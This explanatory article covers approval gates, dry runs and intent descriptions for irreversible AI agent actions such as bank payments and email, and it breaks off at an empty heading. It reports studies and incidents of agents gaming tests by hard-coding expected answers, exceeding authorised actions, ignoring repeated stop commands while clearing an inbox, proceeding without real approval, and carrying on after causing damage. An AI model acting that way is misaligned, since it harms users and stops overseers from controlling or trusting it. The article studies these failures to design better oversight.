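# Dry runs and intent descriptions for irreversible AI agent actions such as payments and email

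## What dry runs and intent descriptions are

Dry runs and intent descriptions are two ways to find out what an AI agent is about to do. In a dry run, software runs the real logic of an action but withholds its lasting effects, so that someone can see what the action would do. An intent description is a statement, in the agent's own words, of what it is about to do. Developers use both at approval gates, where software holds an action until a reviewer, either a person or another automated system, allows it. Gates matter most for irreversible actions, which the agent's user cannot fully undo without unacceptable expense or effort. Common examples are sending money and sending email.

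Reviewers have to decide before the action happens, so they can only approve a stand-in for the outcome, and the value of their approval depends on what that stand-in is.

### How an agent acts

An agent is a language model that acts through software tools. The model produces only text, and other software carries out the actions. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes this arrangement as a contract. The developer lists the available operations and the form their inputs take, and the model decides when to request one. To do so, it outputs a tool call, which is the exact instruction to a program, with arguments such as a payee and an amount. The developer's code reads the call, runs the operation and returns the result to the model. This loop repeats until the model stops issuing calls. The model receives only the developer's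 specification of a tool's inputs and any results, not the code behind the tool.

The approval gate therefore goes between the request and the execution. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide to the company's agent framework, describes one such gate. When the agent's code calls a tool that the developer has marked for approval, the software records the method and its arguments, then pauses before the tool runs. The guide lists payments and emails among the actions worth confirming. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call, and that applications show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 systems with approval gates and found that most request approval for single commands or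 calls.

In an invented example, a small firm tells its agent to "pay Harlow Print's March invoice and let them know". The invoice is for €4,180, and the firm's account holds €9,600. The agent needs one tool call for the payment and another for the notice. The notice goes to one address that, unknown to the user, forwards to 46 people.

### Why a payment differs from an edited file

If the agent had instead overwritten a file on the firm's own computer, software could have undone a mistake by restoring a copy made beforehand. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed architecture for safer agents, takes a snapshot of whatever an action will touch before any file overwrite, deletion, configuration change or database write. The idea comes from database transaction logs. *Parallax* acknowledges that snapshots cannot guarantee that sent emails or calls to other companies' services can be undone, and it recommends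 human approval before irreversible actions of that kind.

Payments and emails are hard to undo because they reach another party, who need not give them back. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (consolidated text on EUR-Lex), a payer generally cannot revoke a payment order once the bank has received it, unless the bank agrees. The money must normally reach the payee's bank by the end of the next business day. If the payer gave the wrong account number, a bank that followed it has executed the payment correctly. The bank must still make reasonable efforts to recover the money and, if those fail, give the payer the information needed to file a legal claim. In Britain, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* contain the same bar on revoking an order after receipt. The EU has agreed replacement rules, but in its briefing *Impact of PSD3* (2026), the law firm Clifford Chance expects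 them to apply only from about the first half of 2028, with the provisions on verifying payees following six months later.

Some payments are less final. The directive gives payers a right to a refund on euro direct debits, generally for eight weeks. An agent that pays an invoice by ordinary bank transfer has no such right, so "payment" is too broad a category for deciding what is irreversible.

Email has no refund right, and it can be hard to know how many people a message will reach. *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), the mail transfer standard, allows a single address to stand for many mailboxes. The recipient's mail system expands the address and delivers a copy to each mailbox. If the address is a mailing list as the standard defines it, error messages go to the list's administrator instead of the original sender. The firm in the example could therefore send its notice, see no error, and never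 learn that the notice had 46 readers.

### Description, call, preview and outcome

"What the agent is going to do" can mean four things. The notice to Harlow Print illustrates all of them.

| | What it is | In the example | What approving it warrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | The agent's own statement of what it is about to do | "I will tell Harlow Print that we have paid" | The purpose is right, provided the statement is true |
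| Tool call | The exact instruction, with its arguments | Send this text to this one address | This instruction may run with these arguments |
| Preview | The effects that software has computed for the pending call | One message leaves, addressed to one recipient | These effects are acceptable, as far as the software could see and as things stood when it looked |
| Outcome | What happens in the world after the call runs | 46 people receive the message | Nothing in advance, because it does not exist yet |

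An approval request is everything the reviewer sees on screen when deciding, and it often mixes several of these. Cloudflare's guide advises developers to show users "exactly what the action will do, including all arguments". The arguments are part of the call, but they may not show what the action will do.

The description and the call are separate pieces of data. The agent writes both, and nothing in the mechanism forces them to agree. The agent could state that it is paying the March invoice and issue a call that pays February's, or one that pays the wrong amount, such as €4,810. Ordinary software can also cause a mismatch without the agent's involvement. In Cloudflare's sample code, the card that asks for approval of an expense takes its headline amount from a field that the code fills with a placeholder zero. A developer who copied the sample unchanged would show reviewers a heading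 of $0 above a message with the real sum.

For payments, a mismatch of this kind has legal consequences. Under the directive, the bank is liable only for following the account number, even if the payer supplies other details. If a reviewer reads "Harlow Print" and approves, but the number in the call belongs to another account holder, the reviewer has approved a payment to that account holder.

To check an action against the instruction, a reviewer needs the agent's description of what the action is for as well as the call itself. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, point out that a tool call does not show its own purpose. In their example, a command disables one line of a test file. The agent might be running an experiment or silencing a test that it cannot pass, and the command is identical either way. Similarly, the payment of €4,180 to an account number could be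 for the March invoice or for a duplicate of an invoice the firm has already paid.

Bobadilla and colleagues treat the description as a claim to check against evidence. Their system refuses to run a shell command unless the agent declares what kind of act it is and gives a reason. The system then compares the declared kind with the changes it observes in the files. They tested this with two openly available models on programming tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating. Of 400 completed runs, 49 involved cheating, and in 44 of those the agent disclosed it in its stated reason. One agent wrote that it was replacing a formula with a table of expected answers to pass the tests.

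The agents were more candid than one might expect, though they faced no consequences for what they declared. The mechanical comparison contradicted the agent's declaration in only three runs, largely because most of the cheating went through file-editing tools, for which the agent declared a reason but no kind. The other 41 disclosures helped only because human raters read the reasons and understood them. In the five remaining runs, neither the reason nor the comparison exposed anything.

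There is also a gap between the call and its effects, even when the agent is perfectly honest. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two project folders in which an agent proposes the same command, a routine one to clear old build files and compile again. In one folder, the command deletes only the build files. In the other, a configuration file defines "clear" differently, and the command deletes the source code and its history. Anyone who judges the command's text alone has the same evidence in both cases, so they must get one of them wrong.

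Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks in which a tool with an innocent name does something harmful. They paired each with a task that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. Under six existing approval systems, 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, depending on the system. Their own system runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace, reports the observed effects to an automated reviewer, and restores the earlier state if the reviewer refuses. With this system, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and only 1.0% of the harmless tasks were blocked.

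They also found that the reviewer needed observed effects, because predicted effects reduced harm but not wrongful refusals. A preview therefore has to come from software that has computed the effects, not from what the agent says they will be. If a language model only forecasts what a call will do, the reviewer is getting a second description, even if it looks like a test result.

A preview can be correct when the software computes it and still differ from the outcome. One cause is what engineers call state drift, a change in the relevant facts between the dry run or approval and the execution. For example, if the preview for the Harlow Print payment shows a remaining balance of €5,420 and another payment of €6,000 leaves the account before the reviewer approves, the preview is no longer accurate.

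The other cause is that a preview covers only the systems the software can inspect. Wu and colleagues cut their isolated copy off from the network because restoring a snapshot cannot recall data that has already been sent. Their report can list an attempted connection and its destination, but not what the machine at the other end would have done. The Harlow Print notice is an example of this limit. The agent's description is true, the call contains the address the user would have chosen, and the preview correctly lists one recipient. All three are consistent, so a careful reviewer approves the notice, and 46 people learn about the firm's payment. The information that would have revealed the problem is in the recipient's mail system, which the firm cannot inspect.

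### Where dry runs come from

The phrase "dry run" is older than computing. World Wide Words' *Dry run* traces it to public competitions that American fire companies held in the late nineteenth century. Rules from 1888 specify a "dry run", in which the team raced with its hose cart but pumped no water, unlike in a "wet run". The phrase had come to mean a rehearsal by 1941, when it appeared in a newspaper report on army manoeuvres.

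Programmers borrowed the term for a simple option in command-line tools. The manual for GNU make, a program that builds software from its source files, documents a flag called `--dry-run` that prints the commands make would execute without executing them, "except in certain circumstances". This is a limited rehearsal because the user sees the commands but not their effects. It would expose the dangerous folder in Wu and colleagues' example, because the deletion would appear in the printout. But if the deletion were inside a script that make calls, the printout would show only the script's name.

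Later tools computed the changes themselves. A well-known example is Terraform, which manages servers and other infrastructure from configuration files. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the plan command reads the current state of the infrastructure, compares it with the configuration, and proposes the changes that would make the two match, without carrying them out. The apply command makes the changes, but by default it first shows a fresh plan and waits for approval. A team can also save a plan to a file and execute that file later. This is an early form of what agent developers call binding, which means making an approval valid only for the exact action under review. HashiCorp warns that drift, meaning other changes made in the meantime, may alter the final effect, so users should re-check the final plan before applying it.

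Terraform can plan well because one program reads the state, computes the difference and makes the change. But an agent's tools come from many suppliers, and a dry run exists only where a supplier has built one. In the current draft of the Model Context Protocol, a tool's definition has fields for its name, description, inputs, outputs and optional notes on its behaviour, but none for a dry run. Applications must treat the behaviour notes as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A March post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) mentioned "preflight checks", but only among the proposals that a newly forming interest group would consider. A supplier can add a dry-run option to its own payment tool, but an agent developer cannot count on finding one.

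The readers also differ. An engineer who runs a Terraform plan has usually written the configuration, or works with the person who did, and can recognise an unintended change. The person who approves an agent's payment may not have chosen the payee, amount or timing, and may have approved so many similar requests that they barely read this one. They need a preview to know the effects and a description to know the purpose, but a preview is often unavailable for payments and emails.

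A firm that wants its agent to handle invoices must therefore first choose which actions to hold for approval. It does a dry run of each held action where possible and finds a substitute for the dry run where it isn't. It then prepares an approval request for a reviewer to judge. The software must execute exactly what the reviewer approved, and the firm has to deal with the outcome if it is still wrong.

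## Choosing which actions need approval

Developers usually let an agent take actions that someone can undo and require approval for the rest. Requiring approval for every tool call could make paying an invoice as much work as doing it by hand, because most of the calls only read something, such as the invoice, the supplier's record or the bank balance. To choose which actions need approval, developers have to sort them by reversibility and decide how large a possible loss justifies interrupting someone.

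### Sorting actions by reversibility

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files for a user. Every action the prototype proposes first goes through a component called the action guard. The developer has labelled each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Scrolling a page is never irreversible, so the guard lets it run. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the guard asks the user to approve or refuse it. Clicking a button is maybe irreversible, so the guard passes the proposed action to a judge, a language model with its own instructions, which decides whether the user needs to approve it.

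The middle class exists because some tools are general. A click can open an invoice or submit a payment, and a label on "click" has to cover both. A judge that requires approval too often interrupts the user needlessly, while one that requires it too rarely lets irreversible clicks go through without the user seeing them.

Developers can reduce how often a language model has to judge whether an action is irreversible by giving the agent narrower tools. If the firm's agent pays through a dedicated bank-transfer tool, the developer can label that tool always irreversible. If the agent pays through the bank's website, it makes the payment with the same click tool it uses for harmless actions, so a label on the tool can't single out the payment.

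Reversibility is also easy to misjudge. When OpenAI built Operator, a web-browsing agent, it rated actions by how much they could harm the user or others and how easily someone could reverse the result. The *Operator System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a trial of the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled expected use. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of them reversible within a few minutes. OpenAI classed the other five as irreversible to some degree or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order.

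An undo button makes an action reversible only if the user notices the mistake in time and still has the information needed to repair it. A wrong date on a medication reminder takes seconds to correct, but the user may not notice it until they have missed a dose. A user can put a label back on an email, but after a bulk removal they would have to remember which emails had it.

OpenAI trained Operator to refuse some actions, such as banking transactions, rather than ask the user to approve them. The model refused 94% of the time on a synthetic test set of such high-risk tasks. The firm in the Harlow Print example could not have used Operator to pay its invoice by bank transfer.

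### When a question is worth its cost

Reversibility labels do not reflect the size of an action. A €3 transfer and a €30,000 transfer are equally hard to recall, but few firms would want an employee to stop work to approve the first. An expected-loss rule can separate them.

Let *p* be the chance that the pending action is wrong, and *L* the loss that nobody could recover if it went ahead. Let *q* be the reviewer's catch rate, which is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer refuses, and *c* the cost of asking. If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it does ask, a wrong action goes ahead only when the reviewer misses it, so the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*, but the firm also pays *c*. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

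*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose 1% of the agent's payments are wrong, and a review takes one minute of an employee's time at €40 an hour. Then *c* is about €0.67. If the reviewer catches half of all wrong payments, and a wrong payment of €4,180 would be lost entirely, the benefit of asking about the Harlow Print payment is 0.01 × 0.5 × €4,180, or €20.90, about 31 times the cost. With the same inputs, asking breaks even at a loss of about €133. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of wrong payments, the rate measured in one experiment, the break-even loss rises to about €490.

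These inputs are illustrative, and the answer is sensitive to them. The table keeps the cost at €0.67 and varies the other two.

| Chance that the action is wrong | Break-even loss if the reviewer catches 50% | Break-even loss if the reviewer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €1,333 | €4,902 |
| 1% | €133 | €490 |
| 5% | €27 | €98 |

If the agent is very reliable and the reviewer is inattentive, even the Harlow Print payment falls below the threshold for approval. A firm that uses the rule should estimate *p* from its own records of the agent's past mistakes.

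*L* is the unrecoverable loss, which may be much less than the amount of the payment. If the agent pays Harlow Print twice, an honest supplier will probably return the money, and the firm loses only some time. If the agent pays a stranger, the firm may lose everything. A refundable direct debit has a small *L* as long as someone notices in time. The firm can also reduce *L*, for example by delaying payments so that it can still cancel them. The rule treats a loss of €4,180 as exactly ten times as bad as a loss of €418, but a firm with €9,600 in the bank may reasonably count large losses at more than their face value.

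Emails have no obvious price, but the firm can use the rule to calculate a threshold. With an error rate of 1% and a catch rate of 50%, the agent should ask for approval when the firm would pay more than €133 to take back a wrong message. The firm would probably pay less than that for an awkward thank-you note and more for a message with a customer's bank details. No reviewer could spot the hidden forwarding on the Harlow Print notice, so the catch rate for that error is close to zero. Asking for approval would not help there, however bad the result, and the firm is better off keeping sensitive details out of the message.

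The most serious weakness of the rule is that it treats each question separately. People pay less attention when they get many similar requests, so asking more often can lower *q* for every request, including the important ones. Suppose a firm makes 100 payments a month, ten with a possible loss of €4,000 and 90 with a possible loss of €150. At an error rate of 1% and a catch rate of 50%, each small payment just passes the test, because the benefit of asking is €0.75 and the cost is €0.67. If the firm asks only about the ten large payments, it gains about €193 a month after costs. If it instead asks about all 100 and the catch rate drops to 40% as a result, it gains only about €147. The threshold should therefore be higher than the break-even figure, by an amount that depends on how quickly attention declines.

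A reviewer can also refuse a correct payment, which may lead to a late fee or annoy the supplier. The firm should count that risk as a drawback of requiring approval.

### When to ask during a long task

The rule applies to a single action, but agents often work through dozens of steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise existing agents on tasks such as travel planning and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Most agents leave checking to the end, which seven of the eight disliked. When something had gone wrong, participants typically checked the result, read through the history to find the error, corrected it, and had the agent redo the work from there.

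The researchers built a model around that sequence. It spaces checks to minimise the expected time for the whole task, including the checks and any repairs. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 3 of a 30-step task. If the user looks only at the end, the agent has to redo 27 later steps. If the user also looks after step 10, it has to redo only seven. But each check takes time, so checking after every step would also be wasteful.

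In a test of the model, 48 participants supervised agents and repaired their mistakes in three kinds of task, both with the model's intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. This is good evidence against leaving all checking to the end, but the experiment did not compare the model's schedule with asking before each risky step.

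Scheduling checks to minimise time is not enough for irreversible steps, because it only accounts for the time needed to find a mistake, fix it and redo the work. Redoing a step only works if the agent can return to the situation before the error. Suppose the firm's agent reads the invoice, looks up the supplier's account number, checks the balance, makes the payment and then writes the notice. If it picks the wrong account number and the next scheduled check comes after the notice, the agent can look up the right number in a few seconds but cannot recover the €4,180 it has already paid.

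A schedule that converted money into time would put a check before the payment, since €4,180 is worth 104.5 hours of work at €40 an hour. In practice, it is simpler to always put a check immediately before each irreversible step and let a model like that of Zhou and colleagues schedule the other checks. The reviewer at an irreversible step should also look at the steps that led up to it, since a payment can go wrong because of an account number the agent chose two steps earlier.

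### Asking the model to ask

Once a developer has decided which actions need approval, they can tell or train the model to ask for approval before taking them. Alternatively, they can build an approval gate, which works whether or not the model asks.

OpenAI relied heavily on training to make Operator ask the user before finalising actions with effects in the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. On 607 test tasks covering 20 categories of risky action, the model asked in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have. When OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to a newer model in May, the figure rose to 94%, and the new model asked before every financial transaction in the test set.

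OpenAI also estimated that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. The model asks for confirmation 92% of the time, so if mistakes were spread evenly over the test cases, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they were shown to achieve that reduction. If they caught only half, the risk would fall by 46%. The estimate is best read as an upper limit on what confirmations could achieve with very attentive users.

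Newer tests measure what the agent does in the end. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports tests in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items that can lead to mistakes. OpenAI ran them with and without a written confirmation policy, which tells the model when it must pause for the user's approval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, the policy reduced the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and of unauthorised messages to outsiders from 12.9% to 8.4%. GPT-6 Astra's rates were much lower even without the policy, at 6.8% and 1.7%, and fell to 4.3% and 1.4% with it.

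OpenAI designed these tasks to be difficult, so the rates are not estimates of how often models make errors in everyday use. They do suggest that written instructions greatly reduce unauthorised payments by a model that often makes them, but only slightly reduce those by a model that rarely does. Both kinds of model still make some unauthorised payments with the instructions.

A model can also ask for permission and then go ahead without an answer. The same system card includes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Astra faced difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. Astra often asked the user for permission to take certain actions (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated.

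In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, was using OpenClaw, an agent that ran on her own computer, to tidy her email. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she says she told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software condenses the earlier conversation to fit the model's limited working memory. Compaction removed her instruction, and the agent began to clear the inbox.

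Yue's screenshot shows her telling the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept running commands. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, she had to run to the computer to shut down the processes. The commands in the screenshot move emails to the trash, and mail services usually let users restore trashed emails for a while, so she may have been able to recover most of them. If the agent had been sending emails instead, she could not have undone it.

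*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how often agents exceed what their users authorised, which one anecdote cannot show. The team, mostly from Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon, collected 44 documented cases and built 286 tasks from them. For each task, they specified in advance at least one action outside the user's request. They deliberately left that action technically possible but made sure the agent could finish the job without it. They ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

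The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs, and the lowest rate for any combination of model, reasoning effort and framework was 10.5%. More reasoning made almost no difference. The rate was also about the same, at 19.1%, among runs that completed the task, so a firm that checked only whether Harlow Print had received its money would miss these failures.

The agents also overstepped about as often when the action would do direct harm (17.9%) as when it would not (20.8%). The difference was not statistically significant. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the model's judgement, because under the expected-loss rule an agent should be more cautious as the possible loss grows.

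The tasks behind the 19.2% figure came from known failures and included pressures to overstep, so it is not a realistic value of *p* for routine invoices. It shows what can happen when only the user's wording limits the agent.

Agents consulted the simulated user before finishing in only 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area. But they did not assign agents to ask or not to ask, so asking may partly be a sign that the agent was already acting carefully.

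### Gates in software

A software gate does not depend on the model's memory or judgement. If Yue's mail tool had required approval for every deletion, the gate would have stayed in place even if compaction removed her instruction. A developer can also build the expected-loss threshold into a gate for payments. The amount is one of the arguments in the tool call, so a few lines of code can hold every transfer above a chosen sum.

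Such a gate is less useful for emails, since the risk is often in the text, which a simple condition cannot assess. The developer then has to hold every message to an outside address or let a language model choose which to hold, as Magentic-UI does for clicks. Even with a gate, it is useful for the agent to ask its own questions. For example, an agent that notices two invoices with the same number can ask about them even if both are below the threshold.

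Commercial products offer less choice than this. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey from the University of Washington, examined 21 proposed systems for letting users set an agent's permissions. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. They found that these products tended either to ask the user very often or to leave the decision to an automated reviewer that the user could barely see or control.

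ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve any in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail without asking, although the chat mode needed permission. Codex had an automated reviewer that users could switch on or off, but only for all tools at once.

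Claude had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". It once created an email draft without asking even though "Needs approval" was selected, and the logged tool call was marked as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. A draft is easy to delete, so the lapse did no harm. But a user who picks "Needs approval" would reasonably expect to see every request, and the only stricter option was to block the tool.

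The proposed systems were often more flexible. Some let users write structured rules with conditions, and twelve of the 21 enforced permissions predictably, either with ordinary code or by asking the user. No system fully combined predictable enforcement with formally defined rules and little effort for the user. The commercial settings that Michael and Roesner describe don't depend on the size of a payment, so a firm that wants its agent to ask for approval only on payments above €500 would probably have to build that check itself.

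## Running an action without its effects

After a gate stops a payment or an email, software can try to work out what the action would do. Some dry runs check only that the call is well formed, while others carry out the whole action on a copy. A dry run that covers more of the real action can expose more mistakes, but it takes more work to build.

### From checking arguments to test modes

The simplest dry run checks only the arguments. SendGrid, which sends email for other companies' software, offers one. According to SendGrid's *Sandbox Mode*, the service checks the form, type and structure of a request, then stops without delivering the email, recording delivery events or charging for the request. The developer learns that the request is valid, but not who would read the message.

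Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested such checks on 9,930 shell commands. A fifth were valid, and the rest contained deliberate errors. The software checked each command's syntax, whether the program existed and whether it accepted the options given. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones, typically taking about 2.5 milliseconds per command. All the false alarms came from the check on options, which relied on incomplete help texts.

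"Invalid" here means the command could not run as written. An order to pay €4,810 instead of €4,180 is valid, so an argument check would let it through.

Software that computes a plan, as Terraform does for servers, also reads the current state of whatever the action would change. The main drawback is the time and requests this takes. HashiCorp, Terraform's developer, lets users skip this step but warns that the plan may then be incomplete or wrong. A saved plan also contains any passwords or other sensitive values in readable form, so the team has to protect the file.

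In a provider's test mode, the provider's system processes the request. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, has a dry run that works this way. Its design document, *KEP-576* (2018), describes two versions. In the client version, the user's computer prints the request it would have sent. In the server version, the server validates the request, fills in missing values and applies its rules as usual, but doesn't save the result. A user who rehearses creating something that already exists gets the same error as in a real run.

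A server-side dry run still leaves out everything that would happen after saving. For example, according to the documentation for Knative, a platform built on Kubernetes, no programs start and the server does not contact external systems.

Other test modes run more of the real system but on artificial data. Twilio's *safely test your sending speed* describes a test domain where SendGrid accepts every message and immediately deletes it. The messages go through the real sending system, so they use the normal credits. But the developer has to replace the real recipient's address with a test address, so the test can't show whether the agent chose the right recipient.

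Payment test environments typically have the same limitation, because they use invented accounts and balances. A test payment can show that the firm's software works, but not that a real payment of €4,180 would reach Harlow Print or leave €5,420 in the account. Test environments are therefore most useful before an agent goes live. For a reviewer deciding whether to approve a particular payment, a simple calculation on the firm's real balance is more useful.

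### Working on a staged copy

The most complete kind of dry run carries out the action on a copy of the real data. If the reviewer approves, the software applies the changes to the original.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for doing this with files. It collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, of which 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness without showing any harm. In 31 reports, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the user can't tell what is in the script.

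In 68% of the cases with a recorded reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Public reports are not a random sample, so these figures don't measure how common each problem is in everyday use. The reports show, however, that neither the command nor the agent's account of it is a reliable guide to what happened to the files.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that stages changes. When an agent's command edits, deletes or renames a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. Later commands use the changed version, so the agent can keep working. After each command, the agent gets a list of the files that changed and can return to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews the net changes and commits or discards them. The agent cannot commit its own changes. Because nobody can undo a leak of secrets, YoloFS asks the user before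 the agent reads a protected file.

The researchers tested this on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, the coding agent Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. OpenAI's Codex, which ran without YoloFS, asked the user for permission, but its prompts showed only the command. The researchers did not count this as preventing harm because the prompt would have given a user no reason to refuse.

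In the other three projects, Claude Code saw the changes and judged them normal. In one, a deployment script had deleted the source folder. The original files were safe because nobody had committed the changes, and Zhong and colleagues count these cases as prevented harm. That assumes a user would notice what the agent missed, which the experiment did not test.

Staging added little delay in a realistic programming workload. YoloFS was as fast as an ordinary file system, except that it took 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. It also interrupted users less on 112 routine tasks, averaging 0.4 requests per task compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone.

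Files can be staged because the file system controls what every program sees. It can show the agent the new version and everyone else the old one until the user decides whether to keep the change. A transfer to another bank can't be staged this way. The firm could enter the payment in a copy of its own accounts, but the transfer only happens when Harlow Print's bank credits the money. The firm has no copy of that bank to test on, and a test on the real one would pay Harlow Print.

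Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a prototype that runs file changes in a shadow copy and holds messages and calls to outside services in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. This can expose problems that no single step reveals. For instance, an agent could leak a password by reading a log that contains it, summarising the log, and posting the summary to a chat channel. Cordon stopped all 45 risky tasks in the team's test before they did any harm, while methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14. The team designed those tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for, so the result probably overstates how well it would do elsewhere.

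An outbox holds an action without running it. A reviewer can read the waiting message but learns nothing about what will happen when it arrives. Unlike a staged file, a held action also gives the agent no result to build on. If the notice to Harlow Print must quote the bank's reference number for the payment, the agent can't finish the notice until the payment has gone through.

Research on agents rarely includes a way to undo even an agent's internal changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

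### Why the tool has to support the dry run

An agent can do a dry run of a payment only if the payment tool supports one. If the tool doesn't, an agent told to do a dry run first can only make the payment or write down what it expects to happen. That prediction is just another description, and it may leave out a fee or a rule that the bank will apply.

Every component that handles the request needs to support the dry run too. In Kubernetes, add-ons can inspect or modify requests, and some have side effects, such as updating a record of the remaining quota. According to Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019), the server prevents these effects by processing a dry run only if all the add-ons have declared that they have no side effects in that mode.

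Ansible, a tool for configuring computers, is less strict than Kubernetes. *Validating tasks* explains that modules without support for Ansible's dry run "report nothing and do nothing". An empty report can therefore mean either that nothing would change or that Ansible didn't check. Kubernetes' approach is safer for payments, because the reviewer should be able to see when part of the preview is missing.

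If a supplier offers no dry run, a developer can write a wrapper, a layer of software between the agent and the tool. Nylas, which connects other companies' software to email accounts, publishes sample code for one. The wrapper checks the recipients' domains and an hourly sending limit. In dry-run mode, it then returns the intended recipients instead of sending the message. Nylas recommends logging at least 14 days of dry runs and checking the recipients by hand before an agent goes live.

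The sample also shows how easily the details can go wrong. It returns only the addresses in the "to" field, so a reviewer would not see anyone copied or blind-copied. It also counts each dry run towards the limit of 50 messages an hour, so 50 dry runs in quick succession would block real emails for up to an hour. Because the wrapper stops before it contacts the mail service, it can report only what was already in the tool call.

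### Previewing the payment

The firm cannot rehearse the whole transfer to Harlow Print, but its software can build a preview from several checks that move no money. The most useful is a query to Harlow Print's bank about who owns the account.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires banks to offer this check, called verification of payee, for transfers in euros. According to the European Central Bank, the deadline is 9 October 2025 for euro-area countries and 9 July 2027 for other member states.

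Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) describes how Verification of Payee works. When a customer starts a transfer, their bank sends the payee's details to the payee's bank, which replies with a match, a close match, no match, or a notice that it could not verify the details. If the match is close, the customer sees the name registered to the account. Euro Banking Association's *Key Challenges for VOP Matching Checks* (2025) explains that if there is no match, the customer's bank must warn that the money might go to someone other than the intended payee.

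The check shows whether a name and an account number belong together, but not whether the payment is due. If the agent enters the name "Harlow Print" but takes the account number from another supplier's record, the check would probably return "no match", and the reviewer could refuse the payment. But if the agent takes both from the wrong record, the check returns a match, even if the firm owes that supplier nothing.

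Correct payments can also trigger warnings. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* points out that banks have no common method for comparing names, and that companies with several trading names are a particular problem. If Harlow Print's account is in the name of a parent company, the firm may get a warning every month. The firm should store the registered name with the supplier's details, or its reviewers may learn to ignore the warnings.

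Customers can usually go ahead despite a warning, but Finance Finland's *Online credit transfers will change on 9 October* says they then accept full responsibility for the payment. A payment tool should therefore stop when it receives a warning and include the result in the preview. It should never dismiss the warning automatically.

The full preview for the Harlow Print payment might look like this.

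| Check | Result | Where the answer comes from | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Name and account number match | Harlow Print's bank | A real supplier to whom the firm owes nothing |
| Fee and exchange rate | No fee, no conversion | The firm's bank | Charges that another bank deducts |
| Duplicate | No earlier payment for this invoice | The firm's payment records | A payment that nobody has recorded yet |
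| Balance | Falls from €9,600 to €5,420 | The firm's bank | Other payments that leave the account first |

If the invoice were in pounds, the amount in euros would depend on the exchange rate. Some banks guarantee a rate for a short time, and the preview should then show when the guarantee expires. Without a guarantee, the preview should label the amount in euros as an estimate.

The duplicate check should search for the same payee and amount as well as the same invoice number, since the agent may have misread the number. This will sometimes flag a monthly bill for a fixed amount, but a reviewer can settle that quickly by comparing the two invoices.

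None of the four checks would flag a payment of €4,810. The resulting balance of €4,790 would look no more suspicious than €5,420. To catch the error, the software has to read the total from the invoice and compare it with the amount in the call.

### Previewing the email

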